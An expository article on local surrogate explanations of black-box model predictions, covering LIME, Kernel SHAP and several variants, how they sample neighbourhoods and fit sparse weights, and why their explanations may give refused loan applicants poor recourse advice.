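# Local surrogate explanations of black-box predictions: sparse approximation, fidelity, stability and actionable advice

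## What a local surrogate explanation is, and two uses for it

A local surrogate explanation describes why a machine-learning model made a particular prediction. An analyst fits a much simpler model that imitates the original for inputs close to the one in question, then offers the simple model, usually a short list of features with weights, as the reason for the prediction. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). In *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME and its many variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues counted 21,343 papers citing it by January 2025.

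### Basic terms

The analyst treats the complex model, written f, as a black box, sending it inputs and reading its outputs without using its inner workings. The input x is a list of features, such as a person's income, age and debts. The output is often a score, which a threshold turns into a decision, for instance approval at or above the threshold and refusal below it. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) points out that a person may be able to reach a lenient threshold but not a stricter one.

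A feature attribution assigns each feature a number meant to show how much it contributed to the prediction. LIME uses the weights of its simple model as these numbers. SHAP, a rival method, bases its numbers on a way of dividing credit among the players of a cooperative game.

A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received the desired outcome, and it has no weights. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who was refused a loan on an annual income of £30,000 and would have been offered it on £45,000.

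Recourse is a change the affected person can make that would reverse the decision. It requires actionable features, which are those the person can change in the required direction. Income is usually actionable, but age is not. Some features are actionable in only one direction, such as having a doctorate, which a person can earn but not undo. A counterfactual explanation may not provide recourse, because it can change features that are not actionable. When Wachter and colleagues computed counterfactuals for a model that predicts law students' grades, the ones for Black students changed the students' race.

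### Simple near one input

A model may be too complex to describe as a whole and still be simple near one input, so the analyst fits a simple model there. For example, no straight line describes the whole curve x², but the line 6x − 9 is very close to it near x = 3. At x = 3.1, the curve is at 9.61 and the line is at 9.6. The approximation gets worse farther away. At x = 6, the curve is at 36 and the line is only at 27, and at x = −3 the line rises while the curve falls. With many features, the line becomes a weighted sum, and each weight gives the rate at which the output changes with one feature near the chosen input.

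How far from x such an approximation holds depends on how sharply f bends, which the recipient of an explanation usually doesn't know. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalize this concern. They consider every function that f might be, given what the recipient already knows and f's prediction at x. The explanation rules out the functions that would have produced a different explanation. It is informative if, with positive probability, the remaining functions allow fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of inputs than were possible before the explanation.

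Suppose the explanation is the exact slope of f at x, which is closely related to LIME's weights. If the recipient knows only that f is differentiable, the explanation is uninformative, because a function can have any slope at x and curve away from it immediately. It becomes informative if the recipient also knows that f's slopes and curvatures stay low enough. So the central idea works where f is simple enough near x, and a recipient can rely on it only with some assurance that f is that simple.

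### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues state the search for a surrogate as an optimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here ξ(x) is the explanation of the prediction at x, and "argmin" means the g that minimizes the sum on the right.

G is the family of simple models that the analyst is willing to show someone, such as linear models or decision trees, and g is one member of it. The surrogate g uses an interpretable representation of the input, which may differ from the features f uses. For a text, it might record only whether each word is present, even if f turns words into long vectors of numbers. A perturbed sample z is an altered copy of x, such as the text with some words removed, and z′ is the interpretable representation of z, written in zeros and ones. The input to f is z, and the input to g is z′.

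The function π_x defines the neighborhood of x by measuring how close each sample is to x. L measures how poorly g approximates f in that neighborhood. In LIME, L is the sum over the samples of the squared differences between f(z) and g(z′), each weighted by π_x(z), so an error near x counts more than an equal error far away.

Ω(g) is a penalty for the complexity of g. For a tree it could be the depth, and for a linear model the number of nonzero weights. For text and images, LIME sets no penalty for up to K features and an infinite penalty beyond K, so an explanation can use at most K features. LIME solves the problem only approximately, by choosing the K features before it fits their weights.

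Neither term in the objective depends on the decision threshold or on which features a person can change, and these omissions cause many of the later problems. A surrogate can be the best possible solution to the objective and still give an applicant no information about how to get a loan.

### Why few features, and at what price

The case for sparsity is that people can use only a few reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) reports that the US consumer-finance regulator similarly recommends that lenders give up to four reasons in a refusal notice.

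Some experimental evidence supports giving people less information, but it is mixed. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) had 8,860 UK adults judge whether an algorithm's decisions on five hypothetical credit applications were correct. Participants who received more information about the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident but, on average, judged worse. The most effective explanation on average was an overview of all the data available to the algorithm, rather than a short list of important features, and even the overview made it harder for people to notice when an input was wrong. The experiment tested how well people spot errors, which is a different skill from working out what to change.

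Sparsity reduces fidelity. If twenty features matter equally near x and K is four, the explanation leaves out four fifths of what drives the prediction. Sparsity also makes a zero weight ambiguous, because the feature may have no effect on f near x, or it may have an effect but have been left out to stay within K features. A larger K does not always make a linear surrogate faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that where f is highly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

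Researchers judge surrogates by several properties that are easy to confuse. Fidelity is how closely g reproduces the outputs of f over the weighted, perturbed samples that make up the neighbourhood. Stability is how little the explanation changes when the analyst repeats the procedure on the same input. Robustness is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) uses a strict form of robustness, which requires the explanation to be a continuous function of x. Knab and colleagues, however, use "stability" for both kinds of change, while *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) calls consistency between similar inputs "regularity".

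Fidelity also measures how well the surrogate matches f, not how well it matches the world. A faithful surrogate may reproduce the model's errors and spurious relationships, as Burger notes in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026). This makes it useful to someone looking for those errors.

### The developer's question and the applicant's question

A developer can use a local surrogate explanation to check whether a model relies on something it should not. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the Atheism class. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on separately collected web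 pages about the two subjects.

They also tested whether people would notice a flaw planted in a classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. They then showed 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier and twelve mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the same pictures with LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample is small, and the same students answered twice with no comparison group, so a second look may account for some of the shift, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

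Local explanations seem to be used mostly for this kind of debugging. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations and found that the main users were engineers and data scientists checking their own models. The people affected by the decisions seldom saw the explanations. A smaller, more recent survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, suggests a similar pattern. In that survey, 70.6% had used feature attribution, and 52.9% named debugging as a goal, compared with 8.8% who named compliance with regulations. Explaining results to end users was difficult for 44.1%.

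Wachter and colleagues distinguish three aims a refused applicant may have: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a different one next time. The last is the hardest for a local surrogate to meet.

They compare it to a driver who asks which way is north. Pointing is enough for a short trip, but on a longer one the road that starts out north may double back, and the driver would do better to ignore the compass and join the motorway. Their numerical example uses a curve with a single input. Someone wants to bring the score down to −10, and a line that matches the curve exactly around the person's current input predicts that an input of −2.5 will do it. The actual score there is 91.5, because −2.5 is too far from the current input for the line to be accurate.

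Besides the problem of distance, the features on the list may be ones that nobody can change. Cheon and colleagues call the result "reasons without recourse". In one of their tests, on a home-equity credit dataset with a simple logistic regression as the model, 92.7% of the LIME explanations given to refused applicants contained no feature that could reverse the refusal on its own. Even with perfect lists, the figure would have been 59%, because only 41.0% of those applicants had any such feature.

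The same output can serve the developer well and the applicant badly because they use it to make different decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes valuing an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. This requires stating the possible actions, the unknown fact they depend on, and the payoffs.

The developer needs to know whether f uses snow in order to decide whether to deploy the model or retrain it. A rough list that includes snow is good evidence that f uses it, and a false alarm does little harm because the developer can check by querying f on more pictures. A list of K features that omits snow is only weak evidence that f ignores it. The applicant needs to know the value of f at some other point that they could actually reach, perhaps far from x. They usually cannot query f, and may learn that the advice was wrong only after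 months of acting on it. Günther and colleagues similarly say that uninformative explanations may not be a great problem in debugging, but are one in legal or safety-critical settings, where recipients expect to be able to rely on them.

### A loan example

A small invented lender makes the difference easy to check by hand. Its model uses two features. One is income, in thousands a month. The other is credit utilisation, the proportion of a person's available credit that is in use. The score is

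f(x) = min(income, 4)/10 + 0.3 if credit utilisation is at most 0.5

f(x) = min(income, 4)/10 if credit utilisation is above 0.5

and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.5.

The applicant has an income of 3 and a utilisation of 0.9. The income part of the score is 3/10 = 0.3 and the utilisation part adds nothing, so the total is 0.3 and the lender refuses the application. A developer using a surrogate fitted around this applicant might want to know whether f depends on utilisation at all. The applicant needs to know which of the two numbers to change, and by how much.

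## Choosing the features, the perturbed samples and the neighbourhood

Before fitting the surrogate g, the analyst has to decide what the zeros and ones in z′ stand for, how to make the altered copies z, and how much weight to give each copy. Because g is fitted only to f's outputs on these samples, these choices determine what g can describe and which part of f's behaviour it describes.

### What the surrogate can mention

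For text, z′ usually marks each original word as present or absent. LIME randomly draws how many words to keep and then which ones, so samples with only a few words left are as common as nearly complete ones. Knab and colleagues note that implementations either delete missing words or replace them with a placeholder such as "UNK". Either way, f has to score broken sentences, and one variant, SS-LIME, avoids this by substituting words of similar meaning. A linear surrogate also adds separate weights for "not" and "bad", so it poorly captures that "not bad" is praise. Anchors, a later method from LIME's inventors, returns short rules that can state the combination directly.

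For images, single pixels mean little to a reader, so a segmentation algorithm first divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called super-pixels. A one keeps the patch and a zero greys it out. The filling can also be black, a blurred copy of the patch, or its average colour, and the choice affects the explanation. With a black filling, for example, replacing a region that was already black changes nothing, so the region gets no weight even if f relies on it.

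Some model behaviour cannot be explained with a given set of features, whatever their weights. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint is in every patch, and greying out one patch leaves it in all the others, so the reason for the label cannot be expressed as a list of patches. An analyst could add a feature for whether the tint is kept or removed, but would already have to suspect that the tint affects the label.

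For tabular data, LIME by default divides each numerical feature into ranges. The explanation then refers to "income between 2.5 and 3.5", for example, rather than just "income", so the reader learns which values matter. But z′ records only whether a sample falls in the same range as x. Lower and higher incomes therefore both get a zero, although a refused applicant cares mostly about the higher ones. The analyst can switch the ranges off and fit g to the numbers themselves. Each weight then shows whether increasing the feature raises or lowers g's output, but g has only one slope for the feature's whole effect.

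### The default procedure for tables

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out what the software does with numerical features:

1. It splits each feature at the quartiles of a training set, so that each of four bins holds a quarter of the records, and computes the mean and standard deviation within each bin.
2. To make a sample, it picks one of the four bins uniformly at random for each feature, independently of the other features.
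3. Within that bin it draws a value from a truncated Gaussian, which is a bell curve with the bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges.
4. It sets the feature's entry in z′ to 1 if the bin is the one that contains x's value, and to 0 otherwise.
5. It repeats this for 5,000 samples and queries f on each.
6. It gives each sample the weight exp(−‖1−z′‖²/2ν²), where the kernel width ν is √(0.75d) and d is the number of features.

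Categorical features such as occupation need no bins, and the software draws each category about as often as it occurs in the training data.

The term ‖1−z′‖² is the number of features on which the sample and x fall in different bins. With ten features, ν² is 7.5, so a sample with m differences has weight exp(−m/15). LIME's documentation gives a slightly different width, 0.75√d, which makes the weight exp(−m/11.25).

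| Features that differ, out of 10 | Weight with ν = √(0.75d) | Weight with ν = 0.75√d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Under the first formula, a sample that shares none of the applicant's ten ranges still counts about half as much as one that shares them all. Most samples are distant, because each feature lands in x's bin with probability 1/4, so an average sample differs from x on 7.5 of the ten features. A run of 5,000 will usually contain no drawn sample that differs on fewer than two. Weighting the samples lowers the average number of differences only to 7.4. For a table of this size, the default neighbourhood is therefore close to the whole dataset with the correlations between features removed.

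The bins also give an odd measure of distance. A value just outside x's bin counts as different from x's value even if the two are almost equal, while a value at the far end of x's bin counts as identical. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that the procedure uses the values of x only to determine its bins. Two applicants who share all their bins therefore get the same explanation, apart from random variation, even if f predicts approval for one and refusal for the other.

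### Drawing samples closer to x

A smaller kernel width fixes this up to a point. Kopper's *LIME and Neighborhood* tested a range of widths on simulated data with known local slopes. When f was linear, any width worked unless it was very small. On data with three features, one of which mattered only below a certain value, widths between about 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the local slope. Wider kernels returned the average slope over the whole dataset (in a simpler test, this reversed the sign), and narrower ones gave coefficients that varied widely from run to run. The more irregular f was, the smaller the range of usable widths.

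Kopper recommends the smallest kernel width at which the coefficients stay stable. Choosing the width with the best fit would not work, because a very narrow kernel gives little weight to any point other than x, and many surrogates can fit x well.

Narrow kernels give unstable explanations because LIME scatters its samples widely and then discounts most of them. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, propose building locality into the sampling instead. On ImageNet photographs, they found that LIME's samples lay about 0.7 times as far from the original as an all-zero image would. They calculate that at a kernel width of 0.25, a sample with half of its 20 patches missing gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, so almost every query to f is wasted. Their formula measures distance by counting missing patches, but LIME's documentation lists cosine distance as the default for images, which would give the same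 sample a weight of about 0.25. The waste may therefore be much smaller in ordinary use than they calculate.

One version of GLIME builds LIME's weights into the sampling probabilities, so that every sample counts equally and, with enough samples, the answer matches LIME's. Tan and colleagues report that this version becomes stable with 200 to 400 samples at a width of 0.25, where LIME is still unstable after 2,000. But by their formula, the method at this width removes a given patch only about once in nine million draws. For a picture of 20 patches, even a run of 2,048 samples would almost always consist entirely of unaltered copies of x, and such runs agree with each other because they contain no information about f.

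A second version, GLIME-Gauss, departs further from LIME by adding small random noise directly to x, so every sample is near x and users don't have to choose between grey and black fillings. Tan and colleagues measure fidelity by R², the share of the variation in f's outputs that g reproduces. With 2,048 samples, LIME's R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, and the GLIME versions did better at every width tested. In a small study with ten participants per task, people rated GLIME's explanations of wrong predictions as more helpful than LIME's (3.42 against 2.33 out of 5).

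But the light noise in GLIME-Gauss tests how f reacts to a slight disturbance, whereas greying out a patch tests what f would do without that part of the picture. As the noise shrinks, the weights approach the slope of f at x, which Günther and colleagues showed can be uninformative.

### People who could not exist

LIME draws each feature separately, even when the samples are moved closer. Garreau and von Luxburg observe that the samples therefore don't reproduce even strong correlations in the training data. Suppose that age and length of credit history always fall in the same quartile. Independent draws produce all sixteen combinations of quartiles equally often, but twelve of them never occur in reality, so three quarters of the samples describe people who do not exist. If a third feature also always falls in the same quartile as these two, the proportion rises to fifteen sixteenths.

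*Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Cinquini and Guidotti, 2022) illustrates the consequence with an invented bank customer, aged 24 with a high-school education, who is refused a loan. An explanation from LIME might give education a weight of 0.9, against 0.3 for age and 0.2 for income. The samples used to produce it include 24-year-olds with doctorates. Few or none of the real customers in the model's training data were like that, so its scores for these samples depend on how it extrapolates. The regression is fitted to those scores along with the rest, so the weight on education partly reflects how f scores people unlike the bank's real customers.

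CALIME first uses a reference dataset to infer a causal graph of which features influence which others. It then directly changes only the features at the root of the graph and uses regression models to predict the features that depend on them. If the graph has an arrow from age to education, a sample's education changes only when its age does, and by the amount the regression model predicts.

CALIME's samples are more realistic than LIME's. On a dataset of red wines, the average distance from a sample to the nearest real record fell from 0.234 to 0.092, and R² rose from 0.489 to 0.683. R² barely changed on a banknote dataset (0.657 to 0.661), and LIME scored slightly higher for a neural network trained on breast-cancer data when the surrogate used all 30 features. Because R² is computed on each method's own samples, the improvement shows that a linear model fits f better over realistic points.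 It doesn't show that CALIME fits f better in the region LIME was meant to approximate. CALIME also handles only continuous features, which excludes many loan datasets, and it was about ten times slower than LIME in the reported experiments.

Unrealistic samples can also be useful, because an analyst who wants to find out which of two correlated features f uses needs samples in which the two vary separately. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that under LIME's independent sampling, a feature that f ignores gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise, provided that the surrogate is fitted to all the features. If education follows age exactly in every sample, the regression may not show which of the two f responds to. So a developer who wants to know whether a model uses a prohibited feature may be better off with unrealistic samples. They are also a reasonable test of how f would treat mistaken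 or fraudulent applications.

### Sampling at the decision boundary

Every method so far centres the neighbourhood on x, or tries to. But a refused applicant is interested in where f switches from refusal to approval, which may be some distance from x. If f refuses everyone in the neighbourhood, countless surrogates will match all its decisions there, and most of them will give no information about where approval begins.

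Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) showed in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that LIME can miss the local decision boundary even in two dimensions. They trained a random forest on points that form two interlocking crescents and explained three predictions in different places. The boundary ran in a different direction near each point, yet LIME drew lines of similar slope for all three, because features that matter across the whole dataset outweighed those that matter only locally.

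Their alternative, the boundary method, generates points in a growing sphere around x until f assigns one to the other class. It then samples uniformly in a small sphere around that point and fits the surrogate to f's decisions there. They compared it with LIME and with a version of LIME with a narrower kernel, which they tuned for each dataset. They scored all three on points drawn close to x, using AUC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other (0.5 is chance). On data about credit-card defaults, LIME scored 0.67, tuned LIME 0.70 and the boundary method 0.85. On tennis results the scores were 0.85, 0.83 and 0.98, in the same order. On the crescents, tuned LIME did almost as well as the boundary method, scoring 0.96 against 0.97.

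*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds slight noise to x to get 150 nearby points. From each one it runs an adversarial attack, which searches for a very small change that flips f's decision, and then a second attack that flips the decision back. This gives two points close together on opposite sides of the boundary. The surrogate is a logistic regression fitted to all 150 pairs, so its training data contain both outcomes in equal numbers, however far x is from approval.

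They tested four versions of ABLE on six datasets with three kinds of neural network. The best version had the highest R² in 16 of the 18 combinations and averaged 0.906, compared with 0.612 for CALIME and 0.502 for both LIME and GLIME. This lead is less decisive because three of the four versions need f's gradients, which a black box does not supply, and the one that uses only queries averaged 0.831. More importantly, each method's R² was again measured on points drawn by its own procedure. ABLE was tested only within a small radius of x, whereas LIME was tested over the far wider spread described above, where matching f is harder. The AUC figures from Laugel and colleagues are more persuasive on this point because all three of their surrogates were tested on the same kind of points.

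When other researchers tested GLIME on tabular data, its average fidelity was no better than LIME's. CALIME was slower than originally reported, taking 52 to 65 seconds per explanation against 0.1 to 0.2 for LIME. Such independent comparisons are too rare. Knab and colleagues found no public code for half of the LIME variants they surveyed, and many papers compared a new variant only with the original LIME.

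Boundary methods can also produce impossible versions of an applicant. The nearest approved point may make the applicant five years younger, because a growing-sphere search doesn't rule out such changes. ABLE turns categories into numbers before it searches, so one of its points can lie between "renter" and "owner".

### Fitting the neighbourhood to the question

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) notes that *local* is a loose term, since closeness can be geometric, based on meaning, or defined by the application or the user. Measuring f alone cannot determine the correct neighbourhood, because the neighbourhood is part of the question. Even for a purely geometric question, no setting is best in every case. When Tan and colleagues varied the radius within which they judged a surrogate, different sampling distributions did best at different radii, and the best radius was usually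 larger than the spread of the samples. An analyst who wants g to be accurate for changes of a certain size should fix that size first and then check the surrogate at that distance.

The invented lender from the previous section shows how far the answers can diverge. Its applicant has an income of 3 and a credit utilisation of 0.9, and scores 0.3 against a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the analyst samples incomes from 2.5 to 3.5 and utilisations from 0.8 to 1. Throughout that region the score is exactly income/10, so the surrogate has a slope of 0.1 for income, a slope of zero for utilisation, and perfect fidelity. But it gives the applicant bad advice, because the income part of the score stops growing at 0.4 and no salary would get them a loan with utilisation at 0.9.

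Now suppose the analyst looks for the boundary first. The nearest approved point has the same income and a utilisation of 0.5. Among samples with incomes from 2.5 to 3.5 and utilisations from 0.4 to 0.6, the lender approves exactly those with utilisation at or below 0.5, whatever their income. A surrogate fitted to the decisions there puts all its weight on utilisation. Both surrogates approximate f accurately where they were fitted, but they use different features.

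A developer who wants to know whether the model uses utilisation at all should sample widely and independently, because samples confined to the first region would suggest that it does not. Estimating how much a small pay rise would move the score requires samples from the first region, and finding what separates this refusal from an approval requires samples from the second.

An applicant deciding what to do next needs a still narrower set of samples. These should vary only what this person could change, in a possible direction and by a feasible amount, and include the effects of those changes. CALIME's graph supplies some of those effects but can get the direction of action wrong. It would raise the 24-year-old's education only by first changing their age, whereas the real customer would decide to study and grow older in the meantime. The relevant samples are people of 28 or 30 with a degree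 and the income and debts that tend to come with it. Few of them are likely to be in a small sphere around x or along the nearest stretch of boundary.

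## Fitting a surrogate with few features

Once the analyst has the samples and f's score for each one, finding the surrogate is a regression problem. LIME's surrogate is a weighted sum, g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + … + w_d z′_d, where d is the number of interpretable features and w₀ is a constant. The aim is to minimise

L = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

over the samples, with at most K of the weights w₁ to w_d different from zero.

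Limiting the surrogate to K features makes it hard to fit. If the analyst knew which K features to use, weighted least squares would give the best weights. But there are 2,118,760 ways to choose five features from 50, and about 2.5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose ten words from a 500-word text. The problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of features grows.

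### Choosing features along the lasso path

Ribeiro and colleagues approximate the solution with K-lasso. The lasso is a form of regression that replaces the limit on the number of nonzero weights with a penalty on their size, λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), which is added to the loss and makes the problem easy to solve. When λ is large, every weight is zero. As λ falls, features enter the model one after another, beginning with the one that correlates best with f's scores. LIME follows this path until K features have nonzero weights. It then discards the lasso's weights and refits those K features by weighted least squares, because the penalty pulls every weight towards zero. For example, if least squares would give two uncorrelated features weights of 0.30 and 0.12, the lasso might give them 0.20 and 0.02.

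K-lasso is fast. On a laptop in 2016, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest from 5,000 samples took under three seconds. But it can pick the wrong features when features are correlated. Suppose a score gives one point for owning a home and one for having a job. In the samples, home and job are independent, and each is true half the time. A third feature, "has a mortgage", is true exactly when both are. The mortgage feature has a correlation of 0.82 with the score, against 0.71 for each of the others, so the lasso selects it first (with features rescaled to equal variance). With K = 2, the lasso then adds either home or job and stops. That pair accounts for 75% of the variation in the score, while home and job together account for all of it. LIME's default sampling avoids this mistake by drawing features independently, but methods that sample more realistic people don't avoid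 it.

Near-duplicate features can make the surrogate's choice of feature arbitrary under either kind of sampling. Suppose a model subtracts 0.1 from the score for a card balance above £2,000 and another 0.1 for credit utilisation above 50%, and that real people nearly always have both or neither. With K = 1 and independent samples, the two features are equally useful to the surrogate, so random variation in the samples determines which one it selects. Its weight will be about −0.1, half of the joint effect. If the samples preserve a correlation of 0.98 between the features, the choice is just as arbitrary, but the selected feature gets a weight of about −0.198 because the weight also includes most of the other feature's effect.

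An exact search over all sets of features would not settle which feature to use, since the two one-feature surrogates fit equally well. The choice matters to an applicant, who could reduce utilisation by getting a higher card limit but could reduce the balance only by repaying it.

*Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* (ICML 2026) attributes some of LIME's instability to choosing the features in a separate step, with a different objective from the one used to fit the surrogate.

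### Kernel SHAP: the same regression with other weights

Kernel SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, also fits a weighted linear regression to perturbed samples. In its samples, "absent" features take values from reference data instead of from x. The main difference is the weight of each sample. If s of the d features are present, the weight is

π(z′) = (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

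where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from d. With ten features, the weights compare as follows with LIME's documented default for tables, a kernel width of 0.75√d. Only the relative sizes within a column matter.

| Features absent or changed, out of 10 | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.0014 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.41 | infinite |

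LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from x. Kernel SHAP gives the same weight to a sample with only one feature present as to a sample with only one feature missing, and very little weight to samples in between. Its weights therefore do not define a neighbourhood of x in the usual sense.

The two infinite weights force the surrogate to equal f(x) when every feature is present and to equal the baseline, which is the average score on the reference data, when none is. The feature weights must therefore add up to the difference between f(x) and the baseline. LIME has no equivalent of this additivity requirement.

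The regression's weights are Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when features are added one at a time, over every possible order. It is zero only if adding the feature never changes the output or if its effects cancel, so almost every feature gets a nonzero weight.

Keeping only the K largest weights shortens the list but breaks additivity. In the invented lender example, if the baseline is an approved applicant with an income of 4, a utilisation of 0.4 and a score of 0.7, the refused applicant's score of 0.3 breaks down into 0.7, minus 0.1 for income, minus 0.3 for utilisation. An explanation that keeps only utilisation adds up to 0.4 instead of 0.3.

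Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) point out that the kernel's purpose is to reproduce Shapley values, not to make g accurate near x. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cite a case in which researchers used SHAP values to predict a language model's output on inputs with random words masked. R² was below zero, which is worse than always predicting the average. Additivity also doesn't guarantee that a weight predicts the effect of changing its feature.

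### Anchoring a sparse explanation

Kernel SHAP matches f at x, the input being explained, but uses nearly every feature. LIME uses at most K features, but its surrogate may give the wrong output at x. Koriche and colleagues require a surrogate g with at most K nonzero weights and g(x) = f(x), a condition they call anchoring. They turn every feature into yes/no statements, coded +1 for true and −1 for false, and count the constant as one of the K weights.

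In one example, a loan applicant's interest rate is 8%. The explanation has two weights, −0.03 for "debt-to-income ratio at most 30%" and −0.11 for "credit history of at least ten years". The applicant meets the first condition but not the second, so the second weight changes sign and the sum is −0.03 + 0.11 = 0.08. The low debt ratio lowers the rate by three percentage points, and the short credit history raises it by eleven.

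This is easy to read, but anchoring doesn't guarantee that the surrogate is accurate away from x. If the applicant's credit history reached ten years, the second term would change from +11 points to −11, and the surrogate would predict an interest rate of −14%.

Koriche and colleagues judge explanations by two different errors, with outputs scaled to lie between −1 and 1:

- Fidelity error is the average of ¼(g(z) − f(z))² over the whole neighbourhood.
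- Relevance error is the average of ¼(f(z) − f(x))² over only those samples for which g gives the same output as it gives for x.

Unless some weights cancel, only samples that match x on every listed feature count towards relevance. If f's output is a decision, coded +1 or −1, the relevance error is the share of these samples that get a different decision from x. Koriche and colleagues describe an approved applicant whose explanation might need six conditions to guarantee approval. If the explanation lists only an income of at least 65,000 and a debt ratio of at most 30%, a relevance error of 0.02 means that 2% of applicants who meet both conditions are refused.

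For the invented lender, "utilisation above 0.5" has a relevance error of zero, because nobody in that range can score more than 0.4. "Income between 2.5 and 3.5" has a higher error if the neighbourhood includes people with low utilisation, since they score at least 0.55 and get the loan. So relevance can be used to identify the right feature where a narrow local slope missed it. A refused applicant can infer from a low relevance error that they will probably stay refused unless something on the list changes, but not which listed feature to change or whether changing it would be enough.

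### Why a faithful anchored surrogate is also relevant

Minimising the relevance error directly is extremely hard. An algorithm would have to search through sets of features and, for each set, count f's outputs over an exponential number of inputs. Koriche and colleagues prove that for neural networks the problem belongs to a level of difficulty (NP^PP-hard) that combines both tasks. They minimise the fidelity error instead, and prove that for every anchored explanation with at most K weights

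relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^K × fidelity error

σ controls how tightly the samples cluster around x. Each feature independently keeps its value from x with probability 1/(1 + e^−σ). On average, half of the features flip at σ = 0, and about 27% flip at σ = 1.

The proof uses the samples for which g gives the same output as for x. Because of anchoring, that output is f(x), so the fidelity loss and the relevance loss are equal on these samples. They include all the samples that match x on the K listed features, which alone make up at least 1/(1 + e^−σ)^K of the neighbourhood. Even if all the fidelity error fell on these samples, their average error would be at most (1 + e^−σ)^K times the overall average.

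With K = 5, this factor is 32 at σ = 0, 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3. The guarantee does not hold in reverse, since a highly relevant explanation can still have a large fidelity error when it fits poorly for people who differ from x on the listed features, whom relevance does not count. Minimising the fidelity error may therefore miss some relevant explanations.

Koriche and colleagues offer two ways to find the weights. The exact method is a mixed-integer program that gives each feature an on/off switch, forces the feature's weight to zero when its switch is off, and allows at most K switches to be on. A standard solver searches the combinations and can prove that it has found the best one. The faster method, iterative hard thresholding, starts by assigning the whole prediction to the constant and then repeats two steps. The first adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and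 the second moves to the nearest set of weights that is anchored and has at most K nonzero values.

In tests, the exact solver proved its answer optimal in every case with up to 69 yes/no features. With 149 or more, it did so within two minutes in only two of 60 cases. Iterative hard thresholding took at most 0.14 seconds, though it ran on a graphics card and the exact solver did not. Its fidelity error matched the solver's to three decimal places on 12 of 16 datasets and was at most 6% higher on the others.

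### Anchored explanations against LIME

Those tests covered ten inputs from each of 16 datasets, and f was always a neural network. In the main comparison, all methods used the same 5,000 samples for each input, with K = 5 and σ = 1. LIME always kept to five features, but its surrogate's prediction differed from f(x) for all 160 inputs. The average error ranged from 0.026 on a dataset of medical charges to 0.783 on Nomao, a classification dataset. In seven of the 80 classification cases, the error was greater than 1, which normally means the surrogate predicted the wrong decision for that input.

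LIME nevertheless had a lower fidelity error than the exact anchored method on 13 of the 16 datasets. It was free to give up accuracy at x in order to fit the other samples better, and its advantage was largest where it missed f(x) by the most (a correlation of 0.92). The ranking reversed for relevance. LIME did worse than the exact method on 15 datasets and tied on the other one, with a median relevance error 1.3 times as high. These are some of the results on new samples:

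| Dataset | Fidelity error, LIME | Fidelity error, anchored | Relevance error, LIME | Relevance error, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| COMPAS | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| Adult | 0.144 | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.094 |
| Nomao | 0.190 | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.225 |
| Cancer drug response | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.047 | 0.038 |

On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the number of samples, LIME had a higher relevance error with 100,000 samples than the anchored methods had with 100.

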